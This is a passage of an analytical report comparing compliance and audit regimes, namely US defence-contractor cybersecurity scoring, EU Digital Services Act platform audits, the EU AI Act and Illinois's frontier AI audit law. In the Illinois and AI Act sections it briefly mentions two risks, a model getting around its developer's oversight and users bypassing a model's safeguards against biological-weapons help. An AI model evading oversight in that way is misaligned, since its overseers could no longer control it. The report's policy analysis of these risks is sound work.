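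- controlling connections to outside systems;
- controlling what the firm posts publicly;
- escorting visitors;
- keeping logs of physical access;
- managing physical access;
- having a system security plan.

These conditions make the weights less important than they look. A contractor that misses a five-point requirement fails whatever its total, so the minimum score only limits how many minor requirements it can leave open. A contractor that scores 105 normally passes conditionally if it is missing five one-point requirements, but fails if it is missing one five-point requirement. If the alarm in the chemical warehouse from the start of this report were worth five points, and the label and training record one each, the warehouse would score 43 out of 50, or 86 per cent, but would still fail because it could not put off fixing the alarm.

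The first five named requirements, including visitor logs, which are worth only one point, seem to be on the list because they also belong to Level 1, which allows no remediation plans. Level 2 status also counts as Level 1 status, so if the list did not exist, a contractor could hold Level 1 status without meeting all of its requirements. The security plan is on the list because it describes the systems that the assessor is supposed to examine.

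The minimum score and the named list were introduced after the points system. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery identified both as changes from the Pentagon's 2020 assessment method. When the department first decided to accept remediation plans, John Ellis, a Pentagon official who oversaw audits of the assessors, told contractors to expect both changes, according to Inside Cybersecurity.

Consider three contractors that have just had a Level 2 assessment.

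| Contractor | Missing requirements | Score | Share of 110 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine shop | 12 one-point requirements; encryption not validated | 95 | 86% | Conditional pass |
| Software firm | 20 one-point requirements; encryption not validated | 87 | 79% | Fail |
| Parts supplier | Physical access logs | 109 | 99% | Fail |

Assume that none of the one-point requirements missing at the machine shop and the software firm is on the named list.

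The machine shop can win contracts immediately. If its conditional status dates from 1 March, it must fix all 13 items and pass a second assessment, limited to those items, by 28 August. An outside assessor does this check if one did the first, but a contractor that assessed itself verifies its own corrections. If any item is still open after 28 August, the status expires. The Pentagon can then use its ordinary remedies under any current contract, and the shop cannot win new contracts that require Level 2 until it earns a new status.

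Section 170.21 does not provide for extending the 180 days, whereas a federal agency can get more than three years for its accounting systems if OMB agrees. The section also does not limit how many times a contractor can hold conditional status. A firm could in principle let one conditional status expire and later earn another, much as nursing homes restart their six months by briefly complying.

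The software firm is one point short and could pass by completing any one of its 20 open one-point requirements or by switching to a validated encryption product. Another firm with 22 one-point requirements open would score 88 and pass, despite having one more item to fix than the software firm.

The parts supplier has met almost every requirement, but it cannot defer the one for logs. An outside assessor may reconsider a missed requirement during the assessment and for ten business days afterwards, if the final report has not gone out and new evidence shows that the firm meets the requirement. A supplier could therefore still pass if it kept logs but failed to show them to the assessor, though it would probably need a new assessment if it never kept any.

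The scoring rule also counts a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" if the contractor is reviewing the deficiency and making progress under an operational plan. The rule sets no points limit or deadline for such deficiencies, so a lenient assessor could pass a firm that would otherwise fail under the 180-day rule.

### MORSECORP and false scores

Contractors were reporting their own scores on this scale before the certification rules took effect. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

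The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* lists these facts among the company's admissions. A score of 104 means a loss of six points, while a score of −142 means a loss of 252, which requires missing at least 56 of the 110 requirements. MORSECORP also admitted that it lacked some safeguards whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of its network, which is how the scoring rule describes five-point requirements.

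In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. MORSECORP's contracts with the Army and Air Force required it to implement all the NIST safeguards. The company billed for its work knowing that it had not implemented them all, which exposed it to liability even if the work was good. Under the Act, the government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough for liability, though an honest mistake is not, so an executive who affirms compliance without checking could expose the company to a claim.

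A contractor's employees can often tell whether its score is true, though most outsiders cannot. The Act lets a private person file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the MORSECORP whistleblower. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* reports that the whistleblower was the company's head of security and filed the complaint in January 2023. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent of the settlement.

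Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider produced a lower one. If MORSECORP had reported the score of −142, it would still have been in breach of its contracts, but it would not have made a false statement. Liability for false statements therefore complements a pass mark, because it gives firms a reason to report a failing score instead of inflating it to pass.

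Contractors can face a claim under the False Claims Act even when nobody has stolen any data. In November 2026, two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million. The government alleged, without identifying a breach, that they had submitted inaccurate assessments, lacked security plans for long periods and failed to carry out their corrective plans, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

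It is much harder to establish how common inflated scores are. The MORSECORP settlement was the Justice Department's ninth over cybersecurity since 2021 and the third to focus on the NIST safeguards, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Such cases depend on a complaint or an investigation, so a small number could mean that most contractors are honest or that most false scores go undetected. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two industry surveys in which contractors' confidence in their compliance exceeded their ability to prove it. That suggests many scores may be too high without anyone having lied.

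### The suspension of outside assessments

The Pentagon designed the programme to verify that contractors had implemented the safeguards and planned to introduce it in four phases over three years, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A second rule in the Federal Register (2025) added the requirements, including the 180-day limit, to the department's contracting regulations. Phase 1, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 was due to start a year later and would generally require outside assessments for Level 2 contracts.

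On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the Pentagon blamed high compliance costs, which it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. A task force began a 60-day review. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the department also told its officials to remove Phase 2 and Phase 3 terms from existing contracts.

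The suspension was still in force when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November. By then the task force had proposed several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Contractors must still implement the NIST safeguards and report their own scores, and the False Claims Act still applies. But for most of them, nobody outside the firm now has to confirm the score or check that the remediation plan has been carried out. The Pentagon has promised only "select government-led assessments".

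Some outside assessments will continue because larger contractors want them from their suppliers. In a survey by Redspin, a firm whose staff include certified assessors, only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* also reports that 78.2 per cent of all respondents had outside certification or were still working towards it. Redspin has a commercial interest in that finding, and contractors who care about certification may have been more likely to answer.

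The cost complaint is serious. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the subcommittee that he was quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per person, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary repairs. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he and other witnesses argued that the government labels too much information as sensitive, which brings firms into Level 2 unnecessarily. Lattie did not ask for a lower pass mark, and better labelling would reduce the number of firms that have to pay without weakening the test for the others.

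### Predictability and its price

A contractor can work out from the published rule whether it will pass, what it must fix before the assessment and what can wait. Two assessors who agree on which requirements a firm has missed must also agree on its score. Auditors of federal agencies lacked this certainty because even specialists disagreed about what OMB's definition of substantial compliance meant. Even with the scoring rule, assessors can still disagree about whether a firm meets a particular requirement.

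The usual objection to a points system is that firms chase points instead of security. The software firm with 87 points has an incentive to complete its cheapest missing requirement rather than its most useful one. The Pentagon's rule limits the damage because a firm cannot make up for a missing five-point safeguard with several easy ones, and it must complete everything in its plan within 180 days. Chasing points should therefore change the order of the work more than the final result, provided someone verifies the corrections. A contractor that assesses itself can mark an item complete without fixing it, as the Texas City refinery did.

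A contractor can also improve its score by reducing what the assessor examines. Before the assessment, it specifies which systems are in scope. If it moves all its sensitive drawings onto a few well-protected machines and separates those machines from the rest of its network, the assessor can ignore the other machines. This is good security as long as the drawings stay on the protected machines. At Level 2, though, assessors do not test factory control systems and test equipment against most of the requirements, even when this equipment can hold sensitive information. They only review how the contractor's security plan deals with it.

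The weights are harder to defend for an unusual firm. Suppose a design company's engineers all work from home and hardly anyone visits its small office. Protecting sensitive information at remote work sites is a one-point requirement, so the company can leave it unmet for 180 days, but it cannot defer escorting visitors. This company should probably have to protect remote work sites first.

Adding up deductions also assumes that small gaps remain small when combined. A contractor can leave 22 minor weaknesses open, and an attacker might be able to exploit several of them together, even though each alone would have only a limited effect.

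The rule has some flexibility. A requirement that does not apply to a firm counts as met, and the Pentagon's chief information officer can accept an alternative safeguard as equally effective. These provisions can excuse a firm from an unsuitable requirement, but they do not let an assessor give more weight to an unusually important one. EDUCAUSE, an association that represents universities on technology, has asked for more flexible requirements (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). It argues that flexibility would make compliance easier, but that would not necessarily make the weights fit the risk.

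Letting each assessor set the weights would suit individual systems better, but contractors could no longer predict their results and would have more reason to look for a lenient assessor. A smaller change would keep the published weights but let an assessor who gives written reasons forbid a firm from deferring a particular one-point requirement. An assessor could then require the design company to secure its engineers' homes before it passed.

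SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of over 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review supported the suspension of Phase 2, and that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. A firm's network can change a great deal in the three years between assessments, and the annual affirmation is only the firm's own word. More frequent checks would address this better than new weights, but unless the government paid for them or made them much cheaper, they would add to the costs that led to the suspension.

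## Graded audit opinions on large online platforms in the EU

The EU's largest online platforms must pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Digital Services Act. The auditor grades the platform's compliance with each legal duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. A platform with a poor grade may decline the auditor's recommendations if it explains why, an option that US defence contractors do not have.

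The Act became law in 2022 and regulates matters such as illegal content, advertising and users' complaints. Article 37 requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia. Some of the duties are simple, such as publishing a contact point for users, but others are open-ended, especially the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result (Zornetta 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*), and no auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

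### Three grades and a materiality threshold

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence based on sufficient evidence. This is positive assurance, which most auditors of US federal agencies avoided giving. The platform's auditor grades each duty separately and then combines the results into one overall opinion.

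| Grade | For a single duty | For all duties together |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Every duty is positive |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements | At least one duty has comments and none is negative |
| Negative | The platform did not comply | At least one duty is negative |

Only platforms that have complied can receive the middle grade, although it resembles substantial compliance. Tolerance for small failures comes instead from the materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or deviations, alone or together, would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusions. The auditor sets this threshold and must state it in the audit report, in words or numbers.

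Suppose a platform must confirm receipt whenever someone reports illegal content, and the auditor finds that 3 per cent of confirmations are missing. The platform passes on that duty if the threshold is 5 per cent but fails if it is 1 per cent. The chemical warehouse's outdated label might also fall below the threshold, but its untested alarm would probably get a negative grade and make the overall opinion negative.

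A single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative, so even a good platform will often fail. If an auditor examined 60 duties and each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative grade, the platform would have about a 2 per cent chance (0.94^60) of receiving no negative grades. Failures tend to cluster in practice, so the true chance is higher, but readers still can't tell much from the overall opinion about how far a platform fell short.

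Some auditors have added finer grades. The audit report on Google Play (Google, 2025) separates "partial compliance" from "not in compliance". It also marks partial failures that Google corrected during the audit period or under its earlier implementation report. All of these count as negative under the Commission's regulation, but the extra labels show whether the platform missed part or all of a duty and whether it has since corrected the failure.

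### Recommendations and the right to refuse

If a grade is not positive, the auditor generally recommends specific corrections and a time frame. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report describing the measures it will take. The template X used in its 2025 report, for instance, has entries for each measure's objectives, milestones and timing, and for anything the platform has done since the audit period ended.

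Under Article 37, a platform that declines an auditor's recommendation must justify its decision and set out any alternative measures it has taken to address the failure. The platform must respond within a month, but that deadline does not apply to the correction itself. The auditor proposes a time frame for each correction, and the rules set no general limit like the three years for US federal agencies. No one has to approve the platform's reasons for refusing, whereas a US nursing home must get its plan of correction approved.

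Letting platforms refuse audit recommendations has a good argument behind it. Many of the duties are new, and an auditor may misunderstand the law or the platform's technology. Compulsory recommendations would also let a private firm decide what the law requires, which should be left to the Commission and the courts. But a platform can refuse for a poor reason and face no immediate consequence. Verification mostly happens at the next annual audit, which must cover the period starting straight after the last one.

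A platform has much less freedom once the Commission formally decides that it has broken the law. If the breach concerns a duty reserved for very large platforms and search engines, Article 75 requires the platform to submit an action plan with measures sufficient to end or remedy the breach, including an independent audit of how it carries them out. A board of national regulators has one month to give an opinion on the plan. The Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough and to set a deadline.

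If the plan is inadequate or the platform does not carry it out, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover. It can also fine a platform up to 6 per cent of annual turnover for the breach itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first such decision under the Act, partly because X's public advertising archive lacked essential data and was hard to use. It gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan for the archive and for researchers' access to data.

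A negative audit does not automatically start this process. Under the Commission's regulation, audits are one of several sources of information, so the Commission must build its own case before it can demand an action plan.

### The 2024 and 2025 results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of published audits. KPMG audits TikTok, so it is not a disinterested source. The table converts the report's percentages for the 2024 overall opinions into numbers of platforms.

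| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* instead counts 18 negative reports out of 19 in 2024, probably because the two platforms without an overall opinion still had negative grades on particular duties. In 2025, Stripchat, an adult video site, received the wholly positive opinion, and Snapchat received the positive opinion with comments. KPMG inferred both from the grades for individual duties because the auditors had not clearly stated an overall opinion. Two other platforms, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit report by December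 2025.

The share of negative grades on individual duties nearly halved. Some of this is probably real progress, since many platforms added procedures and documents that auditors had found missing the year before. But the three percentages add up to 100, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, the figures improve when an auditor withholds a grade that would have been negative. The 2025 figures also include four platforms that had their first audit that year.

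Some grades worsened, though the average does not show it. Platforms must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 15 per cent of platforms a negative grade on this duty in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025. KPMG also found little evidence that the quick corrections platforms had made to their reporting systems would work in the long term.

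Wikipedia had no negative grades in 2024 but the highest share of any platform in 2025. The same auditor graded it in both years, but in 2025 it graded whole articles of the Act instead of the separate duties within them. KPMG counted a negative grade for an article against every duty in it, so one serious failure could lower Wikipedia's score several times. The 2025 result may therefore exaggerate any decline in Wikipedia's compliance.

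The European Commission had expected published audits to provide "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". Comparison is difficult when auditors apply the grades differently. In 2025 X had no negative grade on any individual duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations under way. That result is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which makes an overall opinion negative only if at least one duty is graded negative. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason, the number of investigations under way.

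### The platforms' own benchmarks

The Act often uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without quantifying them. Before an audit starts, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must base the audit criteria on that information. The platform can therefore influence what counts as a failure, although the auditor sets the materiality threshold.

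*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examines the audit of Facebook, which is owned by Meta. Meta defined "timely" handling of users' complaints as 72 hours. It considered a user to have posted plainly illegal content "frequently" only after seven infringements in a year, and then blocked the user for 24 hours in the affected country. Facebook's auditor, EY, had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY's audit criteria repeated the text of the Act and added Meta's definitions where they existed. Holznagel found no instance in which EY had told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

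Another example is the right to a feed not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on this setting after they chose it. EY did not raise this as a problem. It had not decided whether the Act requires the choice to last, so it had no criterion for judging the setting on this point.

Holznagel argues that auditors must measure platforms against the Act, regardless of how the platforms interpret it. The Commission's delegated regulation is less clear. Its preamble recommends a grade of "positive with comments" when a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark. Read literally, this would let a platform with a lax benchmark avoid a negative grade even if its auditor pointed out the problem. Holznagel's reading fits better with Article 37 of the Act, which requires an assessment of compliance with the Act's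 obligations, and a delegated regulation cannot override the Act.

The regulation deliberately leaves auditors free to design their own methods. According to Zornetta, large auditing firms objected to this during the consultation because separate criteria would make platforms harder to compare and could weaken the auditors' independence. The Commission's approach let methods develop for services as different as a search engine and a clothes shop, but it also allowed a lenient criterion to stay in use until someone in authority replaced it.

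Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found the same caution in the audits of systemic risk. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of those recommendations named a feature that should already have been assessed, because naming one would have required the auditor to decide what "critical" means.

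Auditors were also reluctant to judge algorithms. In its first-round report on YouTube, EY expressly gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems, and other large audit firms included similar statements. In 2025 no platform received a negative grade on its duties to explain its recommender systems and offer a feed without profiling. Those grades don't show that the recommendations are safe, because the duties mostly concern disclosure and choice.

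Official guidance can replace some of the platforms' own benchmarks. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children through measures such as age checks and default privacy settings. By the 2026 round, most companies were comparing their child-protection measures with those guidelines, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, but an auditor can rely on them instead of the platform's own definition.

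### Auditors who withhold judgement

Many auditors decline to grade a platform's compliance with a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommended this approach in many cases. In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Four platforms received no conclusion on key duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

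The auditors' reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert thinks they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that the Act contains no exemption for duties under investigation, and that EY had said Meta cooperated fully. The Commission's regulation does allow for an auditor being unable to reach the required assurance, if the report explains why. But that assurance need not be absolute, and any auditor may have missed some evidence. An investigation alone is therefore a weak reason to stop, especially if the auditor has already seen enough to identify a failure.

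X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative grades for its assessment and reduction of systemic risks, even though the Commission had opened an investigation into X in December 2023. FTI was the only auditor to do so in the first round. It found that X had not properly assessed the effects of its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

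FTI also criticised how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline content online but limits how far it spreads. X had considered the policy only as a safeguard. FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the content up created risks.

X refused to implement these recommendations, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the Act required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These are poor reasons for not producing a missing assessment, though they would be reasonable grounds for not changing a disputed policy. The Act expressly lists data practices among the factors a platform must consider, so the Commission was unlikely to decide that X could ignore them.

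X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. The negative grades for systemic risk no longer appeared in X's 2025 report, whether or not X had corrected the failures. Changing auditors allowed X to avoid a second judgement on the same problems, although the Act does not require a platform to keep its auditor and a change can help preserve independence. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the auditors' practice of withholding conclusions.

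Auditors continued to exclude some areas from their assessments in the 2026 round, which was still incomplete when Scott and Jahangir reviewed it on 1 December. Their review did not count the opinions by grade. KPMG declined to assess TikTok's measures on protecting minors, transparency and reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of Shein, a Chinese online shop, for similar reasons.

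Other auditors were more willing to disagree with their clients. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would threaten adults' privacy and push users towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. AliExpress, an online marketplace, had rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low". FTI found that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough.

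Pornhub's two negative grades show that an auditor can keep identifying a failure without being able to make the platform fix it. In December 2026 the Commission began gathering evidence for an evaluation of the whole Act, and it aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### The AI Act's route for general-purpose models

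The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies less on outside auditors. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. These duties took effect in August 2025, with a later deadline for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

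A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow the code must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes its own safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model.

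The code requires each signatory to assess for itself, at least once a year, whether its framework is adequate and whether the signatory has followed it. The signatory must record any departures and, if they create a risk of further departures, prepare a remediation plan. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but they assess the model's risks and safeguards, not the company's overall compliance with its framework. Illinois requires a yearly compliance audit by an outside auditor, but neither Article 55 nor the code does.

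The Commission can instead demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. If the provider does not comply with such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

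Before making a request under Article 93, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If its experts found, for example, that users could easily bypass a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the provider might offer to strengthen the safeguards by a certain date and limit access in the meantime. The Commission could make that offer binding by formal decision and declare that it had no further grounds for action.

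The Digital Services Act contains a similar power, which the Commission used when TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded users for watching videos. Binding commitments can remove a danger faster than a contested case, and the provider helps choose measures it can carry out. The provider cannot later change its mind and explain why, as a platform can after responding to its auditor. But the Commission has to find the problem before it can negotiate a solution, and it has no annual outside audit to help it do so. Article 93 also does not require an outside auditor to verify that the provider keeps its commitments.

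## Illinois's audit law for frontier AI developers

Starting in 2028, Illinois requires yearly audits of whether the largest AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" and can recommend improvements if it has fallen materially short. The law does not require the developer to make them.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Public Act 104-0538, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no other state had required independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) notes that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

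### Which developers the Act covers, and what they must promise

The framework and audit duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large company therefore qualifies. An independent start-up with lower revenue is exempt from both duties even if its model is just as powerful, but it must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

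Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028 they must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Illinois General Assembly listed ten topics on which the framework must describe the developer's approach:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- reducing the risks that its assessments reveal;
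- reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- securing the trained parameters of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing the company so that staff carry out the framework;
- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

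Each developer decides what to promise, so it could cover the fifth topic by describing a very limited use of third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the same item in the California and New York laws a "self-described policy commitment". However, the developer has a legal duty to keep any commitment it publishes.

The developer can also change its commitments. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, so a developer that expects to miss a commitment can weaken it first. An auditor will need to know which version applied on which date, since a change could stay unpublished for up to 30 days.

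### The yearly audit

Section 10(d) requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audit therefore covers only Section 10, although Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the whole Act. Section 10 contains the framework duty, the reports that accompany new models, the quarterly summaries of internal risks that developers send to the state, and a ban on materially false statements about safety. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

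A company that qualifies as a large frontier developer after the start date gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report and does not specify the period the audit must cover. Because the framework and audit duties begin on the same day, an auditor hired in January 2028 and told to report quickly would have little conduct to examine. The EU avoids gaps in coverage by requiring the period covered by each platform audit to start when the previous period ended.

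The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or be too close to the developers.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that also sells the developer consulting services is disqualified. The Act allows an auditor to serve the same developer indefinitely, whereas the EU limits auditors of online platforms to ten consecutive years with the same platform.

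The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict how the auditor handles them, for example by banning notes and copies or requiring the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Some restrictions are reasonable, because a leaked description of a security weakness could help an attacker. But an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to defend an unfavourable conclusion months later.

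The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and its rationale, and any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance processes;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given named senior people the power to carry out its duties;
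- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved, and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Internal controls are the arrangements a company uses to make sure it keeps its commitments. Latham & Watkins suggest that they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and written procedures for escalating incidents. The assessment of these controls may be more useful than the overall opinion for predicting next year's conduct, since a developer might have kept every commitment so far only because one careful employee remembered them all.

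The Act does not specify how confident the auditor must be. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, but it also requires the auditor to describe whether the developer complied. Negative assurance, which most auditors of US federal agencies preferred, would arguably not meet this requirement, because the auditor reports only that they noticed nothing wrong.

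Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe and justify them. The Act allows the same redactions when the Attorney General asks for access to the report. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, which implies that officials may sometimes obtain them, although the audit section gives them no right to do so.

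### Two thresholds

The Act defines "catastrophic risk" and "property", but not "substantially complied" or "material deviation". It also doesn't expressly authorize a state agency to define them. Each auditor will have to choose a compliance threshold, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same conduct.

Section 25 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without the qualifier "substantially" or "materially". The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and must do so in court.

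Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review test results at least five working days before any model's release. For one model, the committee meets only two days before release, but it reads all the results and reaches the same decision it would have reached earlier. An auditor would almost certainly find substantial compliance and would not have to mention the late meeting, because the Act requires auditors to describe only material deviations.

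If a court reads Section 25 strictly, the developer has broken the law, and the lapse being minor only reduces the penalty. Courts treat Clean Water Act permits in much the same way. If the court reads the section more tolerantly, a developer that carries out its framework in substance has complied with it, so there is no violation to penalise.

The wording favours the strict reading. The legislature used "substantially" for the audit and "materially" for false statements, so it knew how to excuse small failures and did not do so here. Courts can also deal with trivial failures by scaling the penalty to their severity. Under the strict reading, an auditor could give a favourable opinion on a company that was breaking the law in a small way, and a defender of the tolerant reading could object that the legislature would hardly have intended this. But that result makes sense if the two provisions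 have different purposes, one to inform the public and the other to punish.

The table compares this lapse with two worse ones. The auditor's conclusions are estimates, since the Act sets no threshold.

| Lapse | Auditor's likely conclusion | Maximum penalty, strict reading | Maximum penalty, tolerant reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late committee review | Substantial compliance; the lapse may go unmentioned | $1 million | None |
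| Late reviews for 12 models | Probably a material deviation; overall opinion uncertain | $34 million | $34 million if a court finds the pattern serious, otherwise none |
| No test of whether one model could help build a biological weapon, despite a promise to run it | Material deviation; probably not substantial compliance | $1 million | $1 million |

The $34 million assumes that each late review is a separate violation, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 11. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, or whether a violation is "subsequent" only after a court has penalised an earlier one. The maximum therefore depends more on the number of failures than on the danger of any one of them. A court setting the penalty would have to consider severity, and would presumably impose far less than the maximum for the late meetings.

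An Attorney General is unlikely to sue over a single late meeting, so the choice of reading may affect developers' commitments more than the penalties they pay. If every departure from a commitment is a violation, a company's lawyers have a reason to replace "at least five working days" with "in good time". The tolerant reading would weaken that incentive, but would also make it harder to penalise small failures before they become a habit.

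An unfavourable audit opinion does not by itself trigger a penalty under the Act, and a favourable one is not a defence, though it could help a developer argue that a violation was minor. The Attorney General must prove one of the failures listed in Section 25, which omits some duties the auditor checks. For instance, a developer that skips its yearly review breaches Section 10, but Section 25 does not mention the review. The Attorney General would probably have to show that the developer had committed to one in its framework.

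### Recommendations without a remediation plan

The developer must publish the auditor's findings but does not have to respond to them. The Act requires no remediation plan, no date for correcting a deviation and no verification that the developer corrected it. The following year's auditor will examine the same duties, but the Act does not require that auditor to follow up on earlier recommendations. An EU platform may also decline its auditor's advice, but it must explain why within a month.

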